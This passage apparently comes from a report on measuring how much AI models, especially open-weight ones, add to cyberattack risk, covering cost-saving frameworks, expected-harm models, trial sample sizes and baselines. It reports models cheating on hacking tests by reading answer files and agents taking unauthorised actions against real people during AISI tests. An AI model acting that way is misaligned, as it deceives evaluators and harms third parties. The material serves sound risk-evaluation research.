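This attacker can afford a professional in every row, but hiring one makes sense only in the last. The professional is a better choice than the model when a success is worth more than about $22,600 ($4,980 ÷ 0.22). Below that, the model adds value even for a wealthy attacker. The finding of zero added risk therefore holds for an attacker who could hire a professional and whose target is valuable enough to justify the price.

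### Measuring the cost saved at each phase

A single price per attempt hides which part of the work the model makes cheaper. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, set out Google DeepMind's method for finding this out. They argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a dramatic fall in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or beyond the reach of less skilled attackers. The method has four steps:

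1. Choose a representative "basket" of attack types, much as economists track the price of a basket of goods to measure inflation. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. Divide each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and look for bottlenecks. The costs they consider are time, labour, specialised knowledge and the difficulty of repeating the phase against many targets.
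3. Build tests for the bottlenecks and compare the model, or a person using it, with a baseline such as human performance or tools without AI.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score", possibly giving more weight to common or critical attacks.

Bottlenecks matter because a model that speeds up a trivial phase of an attack saves almost nothing. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe Google DeepMind's threshold for a bottleneck as at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources.

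A hypothetical attack needs 100 hours of skilled work: 5 to find a target, 50 to build an exploit, 30 to move through the network and 15 to steal the data. If a model cuts the time for building the exploit by 90 per cent, it saves 45 hours, or 45 per cent of the total. Even if the model cut that phase to zero, the attack would still take 50 hours. If the model instead only made finding the target instant, it would save 5 hours.

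The baseline affects these savings as much as it affects success rates. If a public exploit already exists and takes 5 hours to adapt, the whole attack takes 55 hours without the model. The same 90 per cent cut, applied to the adaptation time, saves 4.5 hours, or about 8 per cent of the total. A cost score that compares the model with a person writing every exploit by hand would overstate the saving for flaws that already have public exploits.

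Rodriguez and colleagues tested their method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of their 50 challenges. That model is long out of date, but it is still interesting how much its results varied by skill. It solved 40 per cent of the challenges on avoiding detection and similar skills, but only 6.25 per cent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill that most evaluations concentrate on. The researchers set the difficulty of the challenges by expert judgement and did not measure how long people took to solve them. The success rates therefore suggest which phases of an attack may come to take less time or money, but not how much less.

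Murray, Barrett and colleagues prefer to estimate the chance that each step succeeds, and argue that this may carry over better to other kinds of risk. In cybersecurity, it is useful to measure hours saved for a skilled team and the change in success rate for a novice who may never finish a step without help.

### From uplift to expected harm

Neither a success rate nor a cost saving is yet a risk. To estimate yearly harm, an analyst also needs to know how many people attack, how often, and how much damage each success does:

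*expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success*

Marginal risk for society is the value of this product with the model minus its value without the model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the safety organisation SaferAI. The attacks range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state's hackers stealing weapons designs.

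Its baseline is a world in which attackers do not use AI or gain nothing from it. In practice, the researchers assume that any AI the attackers have could not solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. They estimated the baseline mainly from crime statistics covering the previous two or three years, before most criminals had adopted AI. Attackers in this baseline still have other tools and services. In the ransomware model that the paper sets out in full, they can use Metasploit, buy exploits and rent ransomware.

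That model concerns groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies:

| Factor | Most likely value | How the researchers arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (range 1 to 40) | About 700 ransomware affiliates, narrowed to groups of this size that use this method on these targets |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) | Between estimates of 150, 350 and 400, with most weight on what a team could handle |
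| Chance of success | 6.4% | The chances of nine steps multiplied together |
| Harm per success | About $0.8 million | $650,000 for recovery, and $165,000 in ransom averaged over victims who pay and those who do not |

The expected harm without AI is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. Recovery costs the victim about four times as much as the average ransom brings in, so the harm to society is much larger than the attackers' gain. An analyst can use the best-option rule to predict what attackers will do, but has to count the victims' losses to measure the risk.

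Small gains at separate steps can compound. The attackers have a 60 per cent chance of getting in, a 50 per cent chance of running their code, a 70 per cent chance of gaining higher privileges, and so on through nine steps. If AI raised each chance by a twentieth of its value, the overall chance would rise by 55 per cent (1.05⁹ ≈ 1.55), from 6.4 per cent to about 10 per cent. Researchers who tested one step and found a gain from 60 to 63 per cent might dismiss it as noise.

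### What the SaferAI models estimate

No data connect an AI system's benchmark score to the number of successful attacks, so Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how each factor in the ransomware model would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular benchmark tasks. The experts discussed their estimates and then revised them. For the other eight models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five kinds of expert.

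In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm. The largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing. Harm rose further when the researchers assumed an AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks. The number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage per attack each mattered in some scenarios, but none mattered most in all of them. In the models, AI showed no clear tendency to help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

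Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Some of the fall is probably an artefact of the method. The simulated experts thought that current AI might mislead or slow down capable attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also much narrower than the baseline's, and narrowing a lopsided range can lower its average even if the most likely value stays the same. An attacker slowed down by AI could stop using it, so by the best-option rule the added risk should be zero, not negative.

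The simulated experts' estimates were also conservative. On the ransomware model, the only one that both groups assessed, their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

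The capability estimates are also dated. The researchers based "the best AI" on results such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving 55 per cent of one benchmark. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that frontier models have since carried out multistep attacks by themselves in undefended cyber ranges. The 2025 figures therefore probably understate what current models add, although the study also leaves out improvements in defence.

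For a decision about open weights, the main gap in the SaferAI risk models is that they assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, either by getting past a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open model. The results therefore compare AI with no AI and do not separate open models from closed ones. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. This factor would serve the same purpose as *p*, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, in the formula for closed models.

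Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) add a factor of this kind in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They multiply the harm that AI adds by a number for the type of release. A public service counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and open weights can count as more than 1. For example, if a model added $100 million of harm a year through a public service and the multiplier for open weights were 1.5, publishing the weights would add another $50 million a year. Both numbers are invented, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative too. They acknowledge that the evidence is weakest for this multiplier.

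### Small gains for many attackers

In an earlier example, raising the success rate of 5,000 novices by 2 percentage points added 100 successful attacks. A developer therefore needs to know how many attackers would gain a small uplift over closed models before dismissing it.

The release may also change how many people attack and how often. In another invented case, publishing the weights raises the number of attackers from 1,000 to 1,200, their yearly attempts from 10 to 12 and their success rate from 45 to 48 per cent:

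- Before the release: 1,000 × 10 × 0.45 = 4,500 successful attacks.
- After the release: 1,200 × 12 × 0.48 = 6,912 successful attacks.

The total number of successes rises by 54 per cent, although the success rate rises by only 3 points. An uplift experiment would detect at most those 3 points, which by themselves account for 300 of the 2,412 extra successes. The researchers decide how many people take part and how many tasks they attempt, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster.

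AI may not remove the limits on growth in the number of attacks. The human experts in the SaferAI study noted that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is often not technical. For example, LockBit, once the most active ransomware gang, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. More attacks also attract more police attention. In the SaferAI results, the number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that changed the harm most.

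Even a small proportional rise in cybercrime would be expensive. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A release that raised this cost by 1 per cent would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The estimate includes spending on defence, which might not grow in proportion to attacks, so the true increase could be lower.

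Laws written around catastrophes could miss harm spread across many smaller incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. Ten thousand extra ransomware attacks at $0.8 million each would cost $8 billion, but no single attack would come close to that threshold.

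## Why experiments seldom include every baseline, and how one could

To apply the best-option rule, an analyst needs the success rate of every alternative, measured on the same tasks and with similar people. None of the main cyber experiments provides all of these rates. A dash in the table means that the published account mentions no such comparison.

| Study | Web search | Attack tools | Published exploits | Hired attacker | Another AI model |
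|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, Llama 3 | Yes | Separate tests | – | – | Separate tests |
| Che and colleagues, code for novices | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Basque and colleagues, reverse engineering | – | IDA Pro | – | – | – |
| Aguirre and colleagues, RAND's trial | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | – | – |
| Fang and colleagues, known flaws | – | Yes | For the model only | – | Yes |
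| Zhu and colleagues, flaws without descriptions | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, ARTEMIS | – | – | – | Vetted professionals | Yes |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| AISI, July 2026 | – | – | – | – | Yes |

No row has more than two baselines on the same tasks, unless RAND's control groups had more resources than the trial's summary mentions. Some comparisons, such as the one Schachner and Wachter make with the previous year's competitors, don't fit any of the columns.

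Meta's researchers compared Llama 3 405B with three alternatives, but not on the same tasks. When Meta employees attacked practice machines, the model gave them no significant advantage over a search engine. On small vulnerable programs, Wan and colleagues found that the model beat GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model, by 23 per cent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, reports that it still did no better than traditional tools at this kind of challenge. Because people did one set of tasks and models did the other, the results cannot show whether a novice would be better off with a search engine, a scanner or GPT-4 Turbo.

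### What papers on hacking agents compare with

Researchers who build hacking agents rarely compare them with what an attacker would otherwise use. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers published between 2023 and May 2025, which describe 18 systems. Seven systems were compared with an earlier AI system, two with ZAP and Metasploit, and one with human testers. Two systems had two of these kinds of baseline, and ten had none.

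The group that tested GPT-4 on known flaws ran both comparisons with ZAP and Metasploit. Happe and Cito point out that ZAP's quick "baseline" scan stops after one minute by default, which is too short to test a website properly. If a paper gives ZAP's score without its settings, readers therefore can't rule out that the scanner hardly ran.

Five of the seven comparisons with earlier AI systems used PentestGPT, which relies on a person to carry out its suggestions. Its score depends partly on that person, so another laboratory may not be able to reproduce it.

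Nine of the systems were tested with both open and closed models. These tests could have filled the last column of the table above, but they were usually meant to show which model worked best inside the system, and they did not account for an attacker whom the closed service refuses.

The samples were also small: researchers ran each model between one and six times, with a median of five. If a model succeeds in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 48 per cent (the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Five runs can distinguish a model that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails, but not two models of similar ability.

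### Small differences need large groups

The most important reason for the gaps is arithmetic. Success rates vary by chance, so a small experiment can detect only a large difference. Researchers usually plan for 80 per cent *power*, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They combine it with a 5 per cent test, which has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If *p₁* is the success rate with the model and *p₂* the rate with the baseline, then approximately:

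*people per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 7.85 is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The part in square brackets measures how much individual results vary. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

For the invented model with a 48 per cent success rate, the comparison with an exploit database needs about 112 people per group (7.85 × (0.2496 + 0.21) ÷ 0.18²). The last column uses a stricter test, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about the effects of AI.

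| Baseline and its success rate | Difference | People per group, 5% test | People per group, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, 10% | 38 points | 19 | 32 |
| Search and attack tools, 18% | 30 points | 35 | 59 |
| These and an exploit database, 30% | 18 points | 112 | 189 |
| Closed model, 45% | 3 points | about 4,300 | about 7,400 |
| Hired professional, 70% | −22 points | 75 | 127 |

The closed model is the baseline that matters most for a release decision, and it is by far the most expensive to test. If two groups of 4,300 novices each worked for up to eight hours per person, the limit in RAND's trial, they would need up to about 69,000 hours. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million.

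Actual studies are much smaller. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 uplift studies, in fields from biology to law, with the people who ran them. Only three studies had more than 1,000 participants, and the median had 110. With 55 people in each of two groups, researchers could reliably detect a rise from 23 to 48 per cent, but not one from 30 to 48.

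Adding groups without adding people makes the problem worse. In 2024, Anthropic ran a three-group trial on tasks related to chemical, biological and similar weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 30 expert participants and no significant uplift for this trial. By the formula, a trial with ten people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 50 percentage points or more, and the formula is rough for groups this small.

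A non-significant result does not show that a model adds no risk, though developers may be tempted to read it that way. If the open model really added 3 points over the closed one, an experiment with 50 people in each group would miss the difference about 94 per cent of the time.

An *equivalence test* suits this situation better. The researchers choose a limit in advance and test whether the uplift is below it. With a limit of 10 points and a true uplift of 3, they would need about 630 people per group instead of 4,300. But they would have shown only that the uplift is under 10 points, which could still mean almost 500 more successful attacks if 5,000 novices made one attempt each.

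Testing whether one resource changes the value of another takes even more participants. The guidelines for AI trials suggest planning for about four times the usual sample. An experiment large enough to measure what a model adds may therefore be too small to show whether published exploits make that model more useful.

### Money, access and secrecy

Recruiting enough professionals is expensive even when the difference to be detected is fairly large. Each ARTEMIS tester received $2,000, and at that rate a group of 75 would cost $150,000. Similarly, one researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work had used law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

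Even with more money, researchers can't recruit the criminals and spies whose behaviour they want to predict. Seven of the 16 studies concerned misuse by attackers, and such studies have to rely on students, professionals or other experts. These participants have different motives from an attacker and little to lose if they fail.

Few researchers can include a closed model with its safeguards off. AISI and CAISI had that access for their tests, and a developer has it for its own models but not normally for a rival's. Others have to use the public service, so their results mix the model's ability with its refusals. They cannot tell how much of an open model's advantage comes from the absence of refusals.

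A closed model can also change during the experiment. The organiser of a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that a model which had earlier run code and installed tools was now refusing far more often. The researchers no longer had access to the earlier version. In a study that runs for three months, late participants may be using a different model from early ones.

New models arrive faster than trials finish. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. RAND's trial began in September 2025 and its results came out almost nine months later. At AISI's estimated rate, that length would nearly have quadrupled. One interviewee described reviewers asking why a study had not tried some other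 model, which would have meant recruiting new participants.

Some of the missing comparisons may have been made privately. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, and only one person from industry agreed to an interview despite several attempts to recruit more. Developers publish summaries, but another interviewee complained that these often omit whether participants had a day or a week.

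Habit also explains some of the missing baselines. A paper about a new hacking agent has to show that it beats an older one to seem worth publishing. Contest organisers compare human teams with AI-assisted ones, as in the Hack The Box results that Help Net Security reported. Developers compare a model with its predecessor. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports a 7.5 per cent "performance uplift" on a set of hacking challenges, measured against Amazon's own Nova 1.0 Pro. That comparison is useful for tracking progress at Amazon but gives almost no information about what an attacker would gain.

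### Control groups without a convention

Even researchers who agree on the purpose of an uplift study give their control groups different resources. Paskov and colleagues found that some allow only basic web search or tools without AI, while others provide human experts or alternative software. One interviewee gave the example of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so a study of Copilot measures its gain over autocomplete, whether or not the researchers say so.

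Baselines also become outdated, as Paskov and colleagues warn. If good open models have appeared since an experiment, the uplift it measured over web search may still be correct but no longer reflect the choice attackers face.

The practitioners wanted researchers to state which technology or way of working the model replaces, and to agree on standard bundles of control resources for common settings. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend standard uplift benchmarks for cyber operations. For novice hackers, a bundle could consist of a copy of an exploit library from a stated date, a fixed set of scanners and a list of blocked AI sites. Two laboratories using the same bundle could compare their results. They would have to revise it as the alternatives changed, and keep using the old version for a while to link new results to old ones.

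### A design that could be run

One experiment could cover most of the baselines if novices tested the large differences and AI agents the small ones. Its groups would be *nested*, each keeping what the previous one had and adding a resource:

| Group | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | – | Starting point |
| Search and attack tools | Web search | Value of the tools |
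| Search, tools and an exploit library | Search and tools | Value of published exploits |
| All of these and a closed model | The same without AI | Uplift from the closed model |
| All of these and the open-weight model | The same without AI | Uplift over everything except AI |
| All of these and both models | The group with the closed model | What publishing the weights adds for someone who can use the closed service |

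The last comparison follows the best-option rule most closely, because an attacker who downloads an open model can still use the closed one. The closed model should have its safeguards on. If the researchers can get a version without safeguards, another group could use it.

A drawback of nesting is that the results depend on the order in which resources are added. In the earlier four-group example, attack tools added 40 points when they came before the model and 20 when they came after it. The nested design also doesn't measure the open model's uplift over search alone, since everyone with the model has the tools too. An extra group with only search and the open model would measure that.

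A hired attacker is a replacement, so professionals need their own group outside the nesting. If 75 professionals are too expensive, ten would still give a rough estimate. Seven successes out of ten would be consistent with a true rate from 35 to 93 per cent, so the researchers should report that range and not treat 70 per cent as the baseline.

#### People as their own controls

Novices can do matched tasks under several conditions, which removes much of the variation between people. If *r* is the correlation between a person's results under two conditions, the total number of people needed is about:

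*people = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

With *r* = 0.5, comparing 48 with 30 per cent takes about 56 people who each work under both conditions, instead of two separate groups of 112. The same 56 could each do one task under each of the three conditions without AI and one with the open model. At eight hours a task, that is about 1,800 hours of work, half of what four separate groups of 112 would need.

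Other security experiments already work like this. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of fixing vulnerable code, each participant repairs two programs by hand and two with a language model, with web access throughout. Some participants repair a given program by hand, and others repair it with the model. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has published a design for studying hackers' psychological weaknesses that uses two similar versions of each challenge. Half of the participants get the control version first, and the rest get it second.

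Balancing the order does not remove the effect of what people learn from earlier tasks. Suppose the true success rates are 48 per cent with the model and 30 per cent without it, but the half who had the model first learn enough to succeed 40 per cent of the time afterwards. The average without the model becomes 35 per cent, and the measured uplift falls from 18 points to 13. This is a serious risk for novices, because RAND found that AI helped them most with getting started. Researchers can check for it by analysing each person's first task separately, though the result will be imprecise with so few people.

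#### Agents where no person is needed

Comparing the open model with the closed one takes thousands of attempts, and only agents can make that many cheaply. Sperisen and colleagues spent less than $20 on RAND's whole set of challenges. At $20 per attempt, 4,300 attempts with each model would cost at most $172,000, though harder tasks would cost more.

The agent runs need to cover many different tasks. Running an agent 4,300 times on one machine would give a precise success rate for that machine but little information about others. Agent runs also don't test whether a novice could install the agent, notice its mistakes or choose a sensible target. Having a smaller group of novices use the same agents would show how much of the agents' success novices can reproduce.

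Cheating is another weakness. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and checked every transcript. Under ordinary instructions, the model had cheated in 37.1 per cent of successful runs, for instance by reading the answer from the test's files. The average success rate was 41.5 per cent, but fell to 26.1 per cent when those runs were counted as failures, so a comparison that ignores cheating could overstate uplift by 15 points. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it.

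Some things that count as cheating in a test would not be cheating for an attacker. Looking up a published solution is close to using an exploit database, which real attackers do, but reading a hidden answer file has no equivalent outside the test. Researchers should therefore report success rates both with and without lookups, and exclude answers taken from the test system from both.

Agents with open internet access can also do real damage. *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that agents in AISI's July 2026 tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, 8,600 runs would include about 700 such incidents. Giving agents a saved copy of the relevant web pages avoids this but makes the test less realistic, since an attacker can search the live web.

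One practitioner suggested also running agents through the tasks as a pilot before the human participants start, which could reveal broken tasks and unintended shortcuts at little cost.

#### Model versions, costs and retests

Researchers should record each model's exact version, instructions, tools and safeguards. This is easy with open weights, because they can keep the file. With a closed model, they need the developer to guarantee a fixed version for the length of the study. Without that guarantee, they could send the same few test requests every day and watch for changes in the refusals. But a fixed version can differ from the service attackers use now, which includes any safeguards the developer has added since.

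Every success rate should be reported with the money and hours spent to achieve it. Ten of the 18 systems in Happe and Cito's review had a reported cost in dollars. They recommend reporting the number of tokens as well, and argue that a dollar figure makes long-term comparison easier because token prices keep changing. Neither figure includes a novice's time, the computer needed to run an open model or the risk of arrest, so together they cover only part of what an attacker would weigh.

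When a new model appears, the researchers can rerun the agents and, for a while, reuse the earlier control results. Repeating the control condition with a small new sample would show how much those results had changed. The researchers should not reuse results from people who had AI, because novices are getting better at using it. One interviewee expected that a person who had never used generative AI would gain little from it at first but might succeed after six months of practice.

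The tasks also need replacing, because once several models always succeed at a task, it can no longer distinguish between those models. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range. Results on new tasks can't be compared directly with old results, so researchers should run a few models on both sets before retiring the old one.

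### Questions to put to a published figure

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating results, in which a complete claim specifies the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the effect size with its confidence interval, the comparison, the period, and the limits beyond which the claim needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit this template usually goes beyond what the experiment supports.

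The table applies similar questions to RAND's finding that AI raised novices' completion of an attack by 18 percentage points.

| Question | Answer for the 18 points |
|---|---|
| Who attacked what? | Novices, on the easiest of three attack chains. Almost nobody finished the harder ones. |
| What could the control group use? | No AI. The summary does not mention search, attack tools or exploits. |
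| What were the two success rates? | The summary gives only the difference, which could be a rise from 2 to 20 per cent or from 50 to 68. |
| Could it be chance? | Yes. The estimates were generally not statistically significant. |
| Which models, with which safeguards? | Five closed models available in 2025. Half of the participants with AI met refusals. |
| Was the attacker's best alternative included? | Not for anyone who could use another AI model or hire someone. |
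| Did anyone defend the target? | No. |
| Has anyone repeated it with newer models? | Yes. RAND's agents solved every challenge in under an hour each. |

If novices made up half of the 157 participants, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. If 20 per cent of those without AI finished and 38 per cent of those with it did, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 38 points. That range includes both slight harm and a very large gain, so chance could not be ruled out. To detect an 18-point rise from 20 per cent reliably, the trial would have needed about 96 novices in each group.

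The figure is still usable if reported with its limits. Novices with 2025 chatbots may have finished an easy attack more often than novices without AI, by an uncertain amount. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights could not use the figure, because nobody in the trial had an open model and no group showed what an attacker would do with a closed one instead.
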